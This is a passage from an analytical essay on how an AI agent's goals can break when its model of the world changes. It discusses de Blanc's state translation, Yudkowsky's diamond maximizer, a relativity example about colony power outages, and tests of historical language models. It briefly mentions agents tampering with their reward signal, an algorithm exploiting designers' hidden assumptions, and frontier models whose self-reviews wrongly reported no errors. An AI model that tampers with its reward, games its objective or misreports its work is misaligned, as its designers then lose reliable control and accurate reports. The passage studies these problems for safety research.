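Designers can avoid the problem by stating the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, since its sensors stay the same whichever model it uses. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power, has a goal of this kind: it tries to maximise a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers want changes in the world, the signal is only a stand-in for those changes, and an agent might tamper with whatever produces it.

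### De Blanc's translation

De Blanc proposes keeping the old utility function U and translating the new model's states into the old model's terms. The agent can rate a new state by applying a map φ from the new states O₁ to the old states O₀, and then applying U. The translation can be uncertain, in which case φ gives a probability to every old state for each new state, and the agent uses the probability-weighted average of their utilities.

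He works this out for models with a finite number of hidden states. Each time the agent acts, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the new state produces an observation. A matrix Tˣ holds the probabilities of moving between states after action x, and a matrix A holds the probability of each observation in each state.

To choose φ, de Blanc requires that it depend only on the structure of the two models and not on how anyone has labelled the states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match them up exactly, and if they nearly have the same structure, it should nearly do so. He therefore looks for φ together with a second map, here called ψ, that goes from old states to new ones. Good maps let either model do the other's work. To predict the result of an action in the new model, we could translate the present state into the old model,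 take the action there, and translate the result back, and this detour should give almost the same prediction. He measures the error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(P‖Q), which is zero if two probability distributions agree and grows as Q becomes a worse approximation to P. The best maps minimise

Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

The sum over actions compares predictions about states, and the last two terms compare predictions about observations.

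De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and each square next to an end with its old counterpart. It translated the new middle square as about half the old second square and half the old third. The right end therefore has a utility of 1 and every other square 0, which is what most people would expect.

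The example is less comfortable if the agent's goal had been to stand in the second square from the left. The same map gives the new second square a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. The middle square is a reasonable second best if somebody wanted the agent roughly a third of the way along the corridor, but it should be worth nothing if they wanted the agent next to the left end. We can't determine which they meant from the structure of the two corridors.

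De Blanc acknowledges that his method is ad hoc, applies only to finite models with fixed sensors and motors, and becomes impractical for large models. Even for these tiny corridors, his program found several solutions depending on where it started, and he reports the best of ten runs.

Hidden presuppositions pose a further difficulty because the method needs both models. De Blanc suggests that programmers could specify a family of models and translate the goal into all of them before turning the agent on. This would protect the goal against any model in the family, but an unconceived alternative is by definition one the programmers didn't think to include.

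The corridor is also an easy case. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that several problems of quite different difficulty share one name, and that many of them concern granularity, or how finely a model divides things up. Going from four squares to five is a change in granularity.

### Looking for diamond in a new physics

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asks how to build an agent with vast computing power that makes as much diamond as possible. He chose diamond because it seems to have an exact definition, as carbon atoms each covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the agent still goes wrong, the vagueness of human values can't be the reason.

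In *Ontology identification*, Yudkowsky imagines programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei. They build an agent, AIXI-atomic, which considers every possible universe made of classical atoms and counts the diamond in each. It can't learn from experiments that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and electrons around it, because none of its hypotheses describe atoms that way. The simplest hypothesis it can find that fits the experiments is that an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's camera. The agent then tries to make diamond in the universe outside that computer, and Yudkowsky says it isn't obvious what this would look like to us.

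*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) considers an agent that starts with an atomic model of physics and may later adopt a nuclear one. Its programmers give it examples labelled with the amount of diamond in each, and write a tool that finds the carbon atoms in its first model. The basic objects in the nuclear model are protons, neutrons and electrons, so the tool may find no carbon atoms. If it finds none, the agent rates every outcome equally under the theory it believes, and its choices depend on the tiny chance that fundamental carbon atoms exist somewhere.

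For example, suppose the agent gives nuclear physics a probability of 0.999999 and the old theory 0.000001. One action would produce a tonne of what we call diamond if nuclear physics is right, and nothing otherwise. Another would produce a single gram of the old kind if the old theory is right. By the agent's count, the expected amounts are:

- first action: 0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × 0 = 0 grams
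- second action: 0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × 1 = 0.000001 grams

So it gives up the tonne for a one-in-a-million chance of a gram.

The sensible response would be to redefine carbon in the new terms, which Yudkowsky calls utility rebinding. He wrote that nobody yet had even a candidate formula for it. It also involves decisions that can't be settled by physics alone. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon for the purpose of making diamond. He compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. We may know exactly which mental abilities and brain regions chimpanzees have and still have to decide how much to care about them. *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises the related question of where a system that learned only from people's answers to factual questions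 would get knowledge of their values, if it needs that knowledge to carry a concept into a new model.

People don't usually think about aeroplanes atom by atom, and Yudkowsky and Soares both expect a practical agent to model the world at several levels too. That should protect some goals. "Keep the path free of puddles" would survive the discovery of the nucleus, just as the word "puddle" survived the discovery that water is a compound. But Yudkowsky thinks an agent would probably run into the problem long before discovering any new physics, by finding a more efficient way to represent what it already knew.

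### Two colonies and a power cut

A goal that depends on "at the same time" can fail without any object disappearing from the model. Suppose an agent manages the power supply of two colonies, A and B, which are 4 light years apart and at rest relative to each other. Its goal is that the colonies are never both without power at the same time. It schedules maintenance that cuts power to A from year 0 to year 0.2, and to B from year 0.3 to year 0.5. The outages are a tenth of a year apart, so in the colonies' rest frame the agent has met its goal.

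Now consider a ship travelling from A towards B at a tenth of the speed of light. By the relativistic formula for time, an event at time t and at distance x from A happens, for the ship, at

t′ = γ(t − vx/c²)

Here γ is about 1.005. A is at x = 0, so its outage runs from 0 to 0.201. B is at x = 4 light years, so we subtract 0.4 years before multiplying by γ:

- start of B's outage: 1.005 × (0.3 − 0.4) = −0.1005
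- end of B's outage: 1.005 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.1005

For the ship, B goes dark before A, and both colonies are without power from year 0 to about year 0.1 (roughly 37 days), so the agent has failed.

The result depends on the ship's speed in a way that nobody would guess from the goal:

| Speed from A towards B | A dark (years) | B dark (years) | Overlap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.5 | none |
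| 0.05c | 0 to 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.075c | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.1c | 0 to 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.15c | 0 to 0.2 | −0.3 to −0.1 | none |

A's and B's outages overlap only at speeds between 2.5 and 12.5 per cent of the speed of light. The lower limit is about 40 times as fast as any spacecraft has yet flown. At the upper limit, the overlap disappears because B's outage is over before A's begins.

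An auditor who knew only Newtonian physics would have approved this goal. She could check that "without power" means something definite at each colony. She could also write a rule for overlap: if A has no power from a₁ to a₂ and B has none from b₁ to b₂, the outages overlap exactly when the later start comes before the earlier end. This rule gives a yes or no answer for every possible schedule. She would probably worry that clocks 4 light years apart would drift out of sync, and recommend a safety margin of a few days.

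The auditor might even ask whether a moving observer would agree about the overlap. This is the right question, but under Newtonian physics the answer is yes. The Newtonian rule for converting between observers is x′ = x − vt and t′ = t, so time is the same for everyone and any two observers must agree. She could therefore write down the very presupposition that fails and mark it as satisfied, with a proof. The ranking claim describes this situation.

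De Blanc's method wouldn't settle the matter either. The agent can translate the new model into the old one by choosing a frame and treating its time as Newton's. But all frames are equivalent in relativity, so the theory gives no reason to choose a particular one. The colonies share a rest frame, which does give a reason to choose that one, and most people would probably say it is the frame the designers meant. If the colonies were moving relative to each other, there would be two natural choices, which could give different answers.

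The designers may also not have needed simultaneity. If they wanted one colony to be able to rescue the other, the goal was badly chosen, since no help can arrive in less than 4 years.

### Whether the induction applies to artificial agents

*Conceiving the Inconceivable* (Buonocore, Margoni and Pero, 2023) points out that Stanford's induction is about theorists rather than theories. The induction therefore applies to an artificial agent only if the agent resembles Darwin and Galton in whatever made them overlook alternatives. Even for human science, the range of cases to which Stanford's problem applies is unclear, according to Ruhmkorff's *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*.

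We might expect a resemblance partly because agents get many of their concepts from people. In *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, Darrell Rowbottom imagines archaeologists in 1850 who find pictures of ducks throughout a lost civilisation's temples. They are a little surprised to dig up so few duck bones. Later, somebody discovers the remains of an unknown long-eared animal, the rabbit, and a young archaeologist realises that the pictures show rabbits. An agent that had learned from the earlier excavation records would have found every picture labelled "duck".

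Soares has the same worry about training goals. Programmers might show an agent happy people, rated highly, and suffering people, rated low. They may not think to include lifelike robots that only imitate happiness, so the agent may learn to value anything human-shaped that says it is happy. He asks how many other omissions lie in "our anthropocentric blind spots". More computing power does not solve this by itself. AIXI-atomic searches every hypothesis on its list and still never reaches nuclear physics, because its designers fixed the kind of hypothesis it could consider. Real agents also have to search far less than the whole list.

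The main reason to expect a difference is that machines can search places where people don't look. Soares describes an experiment by Bird and Layzell, published in 2002, in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillating circuit. Working on real hardware, the algorithm used the circuit board's tracks as a radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. It would have produced an ordinary oscillator in a simulation containing only the features people thought relevant.

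The algorithm passed the test in a way that violated the engineers' presupposition that a circuit with an oscillating output must be generating the oscillation itself. This is impressive, but the algorithm wasn't questioning a theory, because it had no concept of radio and stated no assumption. A search like this can help someone check a goal, but it is also dangerous, because an agent can exploit a hidden presupposition that neither it nor anyone else has noticed.

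An artificial agent also has no career to protect, so the pressures that Stanford blames for conservatism in modern science need not apply to it. They could still affect it indirectly. If developers reward an agent for answers that experts approve of, it may learn the experts' caution along with their knowledge.

These considerations are inconclusive, and nobody has a historical record of artificial theorists comparable to Stanford's record of human ones. His induction therefore transfers only weakly to artificial theorists. But Rowbottom has a version of the argument that needs no induction from past failures. He asks what entitles anyone to treat a theory as probably true because it beats its known competitors. The question applies to any reasoner, human or artificial, with an incomplete list of hypotheses.

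### What could warn an agent about its goal

If a physicist's theory predicts 20 degrees and the thermometer reads 40, the physicist knows that something is wrong with the theory, the thermometer or both. An agent that wants a room at 20 degrees and finds it at 40 has a reason to open a window, but no reason to doubt its goal. A mismatch with observation can therefore lead an agent to correct a belief, but when the world doesn't match a goal, the mismatch only gives the agent a reason to change the world.

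A failed prediction can affect the goal indirectly, if it leads the agent to adopt a new model that contains nothing the goal applies to. Even then, the agent may get no warning. Soares's agent still gets a number for every outcome, but the numbers are all the same. AIXI-atomic has no failed prediction to learn from, because the giant computer in its model explains all the experiments. The agent that manages the colonies could keep comparing clock readings in the colonies' rest frame without its formula ever returning an error.

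Disagreement may be a better sign that a goal is missing a term. Suppose that one copy of the colonies' agent stays at A and another travels on the ship. They have the same goal and the same information, and neither makes an arithmetic error, but they disagree about whether they have achieved the goal. People at opposite ends of a long valley could disagree in the same way about whether it is raining if neither says where. However, the copies' disagreement can reveal the missing term only if someone has already sent one of them on a very fast ship.

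Moral philosophers can also use their reactions to unfamiliar cases as evidence. Laskowski (2017), in *Epistemic modesty in ethics*, illustrates this with a simple utilitarian rule that at each moment we ought to do whatever produces the most pleasure at that moment. In an example he takes from Fred Feldman, someone can spend the afternoon gardening (+12), going to the dump (+8) or starting to paint the house (−15), but must first gather tools (−1), load the truck (+1) or mix the paint (−2), respectively. The rule tells them to load the truck, because that gives the most pleasure at the time. But then they can't garden, so they end up with a total of 9 instead of the 11 they would have got from gathering tools and gardening.

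The example shows that we should judge sequences of actions, not single actions as the rule does. Laskowski keeps repairing the rule and finding new counterexamples. One shows that what a person would actually do matters, as well as what they could do. In another, two people each do the best they can given the other's choice and still fail together. He concludes, by an induction rather like Stanford's, that we will always be unaware of some morally significant features of the world. He adds that we can still know a great deal about ethics, including that these particular rules are wrong.

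These reactions to cases serve as anomalies, and people can have them without a finished rival theory. In the gardening case, simple addition is enough. The other cases depend on our sense of right and wrong, which the stated rule doesn't fully capture. An agent whose goal consists only of a formula has no separate sense to check the formula against, since whatever scores highest on the formula is by definition what it wants. It could notice an anomaly only if it also had other evidence of what its designers intended, such as their reasons for choosing the goal.

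### Values that nobody has thought of

Rowbottom extends Stanford's argument to values, by which he means the standards scientists use to judge theories. Thomas Kuhn listed five: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Rowbottom asks whether there might be signs of truth that nobody has recognised. Even if Kuhn's list is complete, people's understanding of a value on it can change. Ptolemy used the equant, an off-centre point from which a planet appears to move at a steady rate. Medieval astronomers could replace it with a Tusi couple, a pair of circles that together produce straight-line motion. Reasonable people could disagree about which was simpler, depending on what else they believed.

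Rowbottom calls this part of his argument speculative, and extending it from scientific standards to moral values or an agent's goals is a further step. Kuhn thought that scientific values could be permanent if people kept the list short and left the details vague. The comparison suggests that "fairness" and "kindness" may have lasted for the same reason. A programmer who writes a utility function has to fill in the details, and so can't rely on vagueness to make the goal last.

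Evan Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that our society is probably guilty, without knowing it, of wrongdoing on the scale of slavery. Nearly every past society had terrible moral blind spots, and many of the people who did wrong believed they were doing right. The Romans were proud of abolishing human sacrifice, but they kept slaves and crucified people. We are in much the same position, so we probably have blind spots too.

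His second argument doesn't depend on history. If we are 95 per cent confident about each of 15 independent matters, such as how we treat prisoners, animals and the world's poor, the chance that we are right about all of them is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 per cent. If instead the 15 possible errors excluded one another, the chance would fall to 25 per cent, and if we had to be either right about everything or wrong about everything, it would be 95 per cent. Williams thinks many of the errors do exclude one another, since we can't be punishing the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently.

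One reply is that the historical record is encouraging. *Moral Catastrophes and Progress* (2020) cites Michael Huemer's view that the decline of slavery, torture and wars of genocide shows that people are moving towards better values. Williams accepts that the induction might break down. But he thinks the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, whereas his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

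Past moral failures were less clearly failures to conceive of an alternative. Williams himself mentions that Southern states seceded because they feared the abolition of slavery, so slavery's defenders had thought of abolition. Enslaved people also didn't need a new theory to imagine being free. Most of the items on Williams's list are familiar controversies too. His arguments better support the claim that we are probably wrong about something important than the claim that we haven't thought of what we are wrong about.

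Williams does give one example of a real blind spot, in a footnote. We assume that the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain, unites them in a single mind. But each half may have its own consciousness, and one may use the fibres to give the other orders. There would then be some 300 million captives in America whom nobody has ever tried to help, and the concept "person" would
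have a presupposition that fails, that each human body contains only one. Williams could state this presupposition without a worked-out rival theory of the mind, which is further evidence against the strict claim, but he doesn't say that the presupposition is likely to be false.

Some philosophers would reject the whole argument because they don't believe in objective moral facts that a society could get wrong. Williams is writing for people who do. One commenter on *The possibility of an ongoing moral catastrophe*, an online essay that restates his case, objects that people in a hundred years may condemn us, but their standpoint won't be the one true standpoint either. The objection has some force against Williams, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* notes that even expressivists, who think moral judgments express attitudes, can call some of those judgments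 true. It matters much less for an artificial agent's goal. If designers ask for diamond and the agent ignores a tonne of it, the agent has failed by their standard, whether or not there are moral facts.

Another reply is that morality excuses innocent mistakes. Williams answers that sincerity might reduce the punishment a person deserves, but wouldn't make their life a moral success. Excuses matter even less for a goal that somebody has given to a machine.

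Williams also argues that hedging, the usual response to uncertainty, won't always work. Someone who isn't sure whether animals matter can stop eating them, but on many questions people could be badly wrong in opposite directions, so no option is safe. He also sees no way to hedge against an issue that nobody has considered. He recommends faster intellectual progress, and institutions that can change course quickly once somebody finds a mistake.

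## Tests of whether machines can question a theory from inside

Machines might one day find mistakes of this kind before people do. Some researchers want to find out by running what they call the Einstein test. They would train a system only on what people knew before a great discovery, and see whether it makes the discovery itself.

### Rerunning a discovery

In the most detailed version of the test, a committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough, collects everything people knew before it, and removes anything that came later. The system trains on this material, and the experts describe the problems that scientists of the time faced, such as the behaviour of light. The system can also ask for experiments, and the experts supply any results that scientists of the period could have obtained. The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one or better.

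The problems are hard to describe fairly. Einstein worked on electrodynamics for seven years before he turned to the concept of time, so a prompt that mentions distant clocks would give away the hardest step. A fairer prompt would describe the magnet and the wire, and the failed attempts to detect the Earth's motion, and leave the system to question the concept of time without a hint.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed another version in New Delhi in February 2026. According to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026), he would train a system only on text up to 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915.

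Training a system on text up to 1911 can't show whether the system would question absolute simultaneity, because Einstein had already published special relativity in 1905. The system would also have the starting point of general relativity, Einstein's 1907 idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. It would still have to work out that gravity is a curvature of space and time.

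Both versions also demand more than an audit, because a system has to produce the finished rival theory to pass, whereas an auditor only has to state an assumption and, ideally, give a reason to doubt it. A model trained on text up to 1897 that wrote something like Poincaré's 1898 essay on simultaneity would fail the Einstein test, even though it would have found a presupposition from inside the accepted theory. Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, has asked for a measure closer to an audit, one of whether models can challenge the knowledge in their own training data.

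### Models trained only on old text

Several groups have built language models from historical text alone. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe their model, TypewriterLM, and compare it with others. These include GPT-1900, from Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis, and Talkie, by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford.

| | GPT-1900 | TypewriterLM | Talkie |
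|---|---|---|---|
| Training text ends | 1900 | 1913 | 1930 |
| Parameters (billions) | 3.3 | 7.2 | 13 |
| School science questions answered correctly | 23.9% | 27.9% | 35.6% |
| Events before the cutoff recalled | 13.5% | 20.3% | 53.3% |
| Events after the cutoff recalled | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is a rough guide to a model's capacity. The science questions are the harder part of a multiple-choice test for schoolchildren. The last row measures leakage, meaning later knowledge that has slipped into the training text.

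Only GPT-1900 could take the Einstein test for special relativity, because the other two models' training text extends well past 1905. Luo and colleagues tested language understanding, instruction-following and knowledge of historical events. They did not ask any model to make a discovery, so their results don't show whether any of them would question simultaneity.

A suggestive phrase would also not be enough to show that a model had done so. Newton called the time we read from clocks "relative", so a model trained on Victorian books could easily write that time is relative. The model would have to state, without the prompt suggesting it, that observers in relative motion can disagree about which distant events are simultaneous.

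Even that might not be enough in GPT-1900's case. Language models need extra training to answer questions, and GPT-1900 was trained on answers that modern models wrote freely, so a sentence that sounds like relativity could come from a modern model that had read Einstein. Luo and colleagues took more care with TypewriterLM, building its example answers from passages written before 1913 and allowing only words from the passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "this".

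Luo and colleagues also checked for leakage in two ways. First, they measured the probability each model assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. The historical models assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoffs, while a modern model showed no such drop. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) used a similar measure with events from the *New York Times*. Second, Luo and colleagues asked the models about the events directly. TypewriterLM's answers included information about the foundation of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964.

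They traced both leaks to library records that date a serial by the year it began, so later volumes passed the filter. The same error could undermine the Einstein test by letting in papers on relativity, since scientific journals are serials. The low leakage rates may also understate the problem, because TypewriterLM recalled only about a fifth of the events it should have and may have absorbed later facts that it couldn't recall either.

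Failure by one of these models would be weak evidence about what machines can do. GPT-1900 scores about as well on the school science questions as a person guessing among four answers. The modern wording may explain some of that weakness, since GPT-1900 did better on a test of common sense when Luo and colleagues had the questions rewritten in older prose. But it is still very weak at physics. It also trained on English text, whereas Einstein published in German and Poincaré mostly in French. Royal Society papers make up 0.13 per cent of TypewriterLM's training text, though some of the library books also cover science.

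Building a larger model may not fix this. Luo and colleagues collected about 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and went through them about 2.6 times in training. Companies train their largest models on trillions of tokens, and the amount of text written before 1905 is fixed.

Small historical models might still allow an easier test. Luo and colleagues mention a family of models with 4 billion parameters and cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Researchers could ask the latest of these which conservation laws physicists had not tested in beta decay, and compare its answers with the list that Lee and Yang drew up in 1956. This would test the ranking claim directly and produce a record of both right and wrong suspicions, which histories of science rarely include.

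### Frontier models in invented worlds

The most capable models have the opposite problem. They have trained on many explanations of relativity, so if one of them derives the theory, we can't tell whether it has discovered anything. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues try to avoid this by turning landmark discoveries into puzzles without the usual technical terms. A model might still recognise a famous physical theory by the form of its equations.

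Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, changes the physics instead. He tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in three worlds with unfamiliar laws:

- In the first, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv), so a cart moves only while someone pushes it.
- The second follows Aristotle's mechanics.
- The third, Decay World, has invented laws in four areas of physics.

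A model first received 10 to 12 everyday-language descriptions of what happens in a world and had to work out the rules. It then restated the rules precisely, used them to make numerical predictions about new situations, and finally reviewed its work for mistakes. Each stage took place in a new session, so the model had only the text of its earlier answers. Two language models judged the results, and if they disagreed too much, a person decided.

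The models passed 6 of 15 runs in the F = mv world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's and none of 15 in Decay World. With samples this small, a model that could pass Decay World 18 per cent of the time would still fail all 15 runs about one time in 20.

The type of mistake is more informative than the pass rate. In Decay World, the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got its size wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics. The F = mv world can illustrate how this happens. Suppose someone pushes a cart from rest with a constant force, and then repeats this for twice as long. In our world, without friction, the cart goes four times as far, but if F = mv it goes only twice as far. Someone who forgets which world they are in will still correctly predict that the cart goes further, but will get the distance wrong.

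These models relied on a familiar law without stating it, even though the task had given them evidence against it. In at least two-thirds of the runs that contained an earlier mistake, the model's review wrongly reported none. A model that audits its own concepts could easily fail in the same way. Using another model as the auditor may not solve the problem, since Zhang also found that a model that judged reliably in one world did not necessarily do so in another. Models released since then may do better.

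Zhang's test avoids the problem of memorised answers, but it doesn't measure whether a model can suspect an assumption before observations openly contradict it, as Einstein had to. The test's descriptions contain phenomena that openly conflict with ordinary physics, whereas no observation in 1905 conflicted so openly with absolute simultaneity. A model that passes has shown that it can give up an assumption when the facts contradict it, which is easier than suspecting it beforehand.

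### Zahavy's argument that language models can't jump

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models could not have invented general relativity even with everything Einstein knew. He starts from a diagram Einstein drew in a letter to Maurice Solovine. The diagram shows a scientist jumping from experience to axioms, deducing their consequences, and checking these against experience.

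Zahavy connects this diagram with three kinds of reasoning that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. Deduction draws out what follows from given premises, induction infers a general rule from many cases, and abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy thinks language models are good at the first two. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* adds that he thinks they can do ordinary abduction, such as a doctor's choice among known diseases, but denies that they can invent an explanation that nobody has put into words.

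His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Newton's theory of gravity fitted nearly all the evidence, so a system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to correct. It might have explained the oddity in Mercury's orbit by adding an unseen planet, as astronomers did.
2. Deduction could not have supplied Einstein's axioms, because deduction has to start from axioms.
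3. Einstein found them by imagining a physical experience. Someone who falls from a roof feels no gravity, and someone in an accelerating lift in empty space feels as if there were gravity.
4. Language models handle words with no experience of what the words refer to, so they can't do this.

Zahavy concludes that machines need "world models", simulated environments in which they can, for example, cut a lift's cable and see what happens.

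The first two steps are plausible for general relativity, but the fourth is much weaker. Einstein's falling man is easy to describe in words, and people have written a great deal about what falling feels like. Zahavy offers no experiment in which a language model tries to make the leap and fails. Other people have questioned deep assumptions without imagining any bodily experience. Lee and Yang, for example, did so by adding five terms to the theory of beta decay. Their work falls within the physical sciences, to which Zahavy limits his proposal.

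A world model could even hide the assumption that matters. Many simulations update everything together, one step at a time, so they have absolute simultaneity built in. An agent could experiment freely in such a world and never find a reason to doubt that assumption. Zahavy has an interest in the remedy he proposes, since his example of a promising system is Genie, which his employer, Google DeepMind, makes. His argument may still be right.

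Zahavy also concedes that a modern system that searched the scientific literature for inconsistencies could plausibly notice that the constant speed of light in Maxwell's equations is incompatible with Newton's absolute time. He distinguishes this from finding the right axioms to replace the old ones. His concession matters more for an audit than his main conclusion does, because an auditor doesn't need to replace the presuppositions it finds. Machines could still find them even if Zahavy is right about the leap to new axioms.

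However, the concession probably relies on hindsight. Before 1905, nothing in the conflict identified time as the problem, and Einstein at first blamed Maxwell's theory. A system that found the contradiction would still have had to decide which assumption to doubt, and according to the ranking claim, it could not have known which one.

### Recent results in mathematics and physics

Machines helped solve several open problems in mathematics in 2026. Zhang reports that an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians helped verify it. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's systems solved nine other Erdős problems, two of which had been open for 56 years. 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за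 ИИ* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 helped prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers.

The counterexample is the most relevant of these, because it shows that a machine can refute a conjecture that people had failed to refute for 80 years. But Erdős had stated the conjecture openly, and everyone who worked on it knew it might be false. The model also didn't have to change what anyone meant by "point" or "distance". A hidden presupposition is harder to find because nobody has written it down as a question.

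The results in physics are similar. An OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems, and some of its disagreements with the experts led them to find mistakes in their own solutions, according to Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟*. John Sous and colleagues at Yale reviewed 250 answers marked wrong on other physics tests and found that only 12 contained real physics errors. In The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, Sous predicts that AI will do extremely well on any well-defined problem. He thinks the interesting part of physics begins earlier, when people meet something confusing and build a model to explain it.

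The physicist Suvrat Raju, whom Sky News Arabia quotes, thinks today's models lack "scientific taste", the ability to choose a question worth pursuing. An auditor with a long list of presuppositions also needs this ability, to choose which to doubt. If Raju is right, machines can already help check a doubt once somebody has chosen it, but are less help in choosing one.

The most ambitious attempt so far is an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity that the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published on 25 November 2026. He worked on it with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens, and OpenAI provided the computing power. He claims to get finite answers where calculations usually produce infinities, and to recover Einstein's equations at low energies. According to IO+, the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems that the AI had introduced, and the mathematician Peter Woit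 called the preprint a "publicity stunt".

Even if the mathematics holds up, the theory could still be false. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out that a valid proof settles a mathematical question, while a physical theory that agrees with existing data must still be tested against data that nobody has collected yet. It is also unclear how much of the theory came from the model.

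None of this refutes Zahavy's claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of the leap, because in nearly every case people supplied the question and the concepts. But it doesn't confirm the claim either. A better test would give a frontier system everything scientists know today and ask for a breakthrough in a chosen field. The system could not have memorised the answer, though checking it might take decades.

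### Whether more alternatives expose more assumptions

Machines can already produce alternatives much faster than people can examine them. Sky News Arabia describes a researcher who had ChatGPT and Claude work together to suggest ideas in high-energy physics, choose one and draft a paper about it. The draft took hours to produce and weeks of human work to check.

A system that learns from published research will tend to propose what researchers would have proposed anyway. Its designers could instead ask it for coherent ideas that few researchers would think of. This might help in cases like Brownian motion, where people had the concepts they needed but never combined them. But a system that only recombines concepts from existing papers will not help when the right concept is missing.

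Which assumptions the alternatives deny matters more than how many alternatives there are. In 1904, a machine could have written a thousand theories of the ether, each with a different mechanism, that all assumed observers share the same true time. A single sentence denying that assumption would have been more useful than all thousand theories, which might even have made the assumption look safer.

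Someone also has to understand which assumptions an alternative theory denies. 72news.ru reports that Mario Krenn, a researcher at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand. A theory that physicists can't understand might make excellent predictions without revealing anything about the assumptions of the theory it replaced.

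Been Kim of Google DeepMind has tried to narrow this kind of gap in chess. She picked out concepts in the program AlphaZero that were new to people, and checked that a weaker network could learn them. She showed grandmasters positions from games in which AlphaZero had used these concepts. The grandmasters became better at solving such positions, and their comments suggested that they partly understood the concepts. Kim admits that science has no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle, and that scientists would want methods they could explain to colleagues.

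Generating alternatives also requires a way to reject empty ones. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines a common test for simplified descriptions of a changing system, which checks whether a description can predict its own future. A description that represents every state by the number zero passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, because it always correctly predicts another zero. It failed every time when the test also required it to preserve some chosen facts about the system. An alternative such as "simultaneity depends on some unknown further factor" is nearly as empty, although it denies the right presupposition.

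The same work includes a search that comes closer to an audit. It looks for ways to change the quantities in a theory without changing any measurable prediction. If J is a matrix that records how each prediction responds to a small change in each quantity, the search looks for combined changes δ such that

Jδ = 0

In a small artificial model, the program found five such changes, only one of which was a true redundancy in the description. The other four were symmetries, each connected with a conserved quantity, and a program that discarded everything unobservable would have wrongly discarded them too.

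This search needs the accepted theory written as equations, but it doesn't need a rival theory. If someone had applied it to Lorentz's electrodynamics in the form Poincaré gave it in 1905, it would probably have shown that no prediction depends on which frame of reference is at rest in the ether, and so none depends on whose clocks show the true time. Poincaré understood this and still believed in true time, so the search would not have settled whether true time exists. But it would have put true time on a short list of things to doubt, for a reason physicists could have checked without Einstein's theory.

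## Designing goals that survive an unfound presupposition

A search may shortlist a faulty assumption and still not keep it out of an agent's goals. Designers therefore have reason to want goals that keep working when an audit misses a presupposition or wrongly passes it. Any such design can be tested on an agent that must never let two distant colonies lose power at the same time. This goal presupposes that all observers agree on which events are simultaneous, but outages that happen at different times for the colonies can be simultaneous for the crew of a fast ship.

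### Concepts that any good model must contain

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for concepts that will carry over into another model whatever that model is like. Their results concern latents, which are quantities that nobody observes directly but that explain what people do observe, as a coin's bias explains its tosses. Suppose Alice and Bob each model the same two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

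- Mediation: Λ accounts for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one from the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
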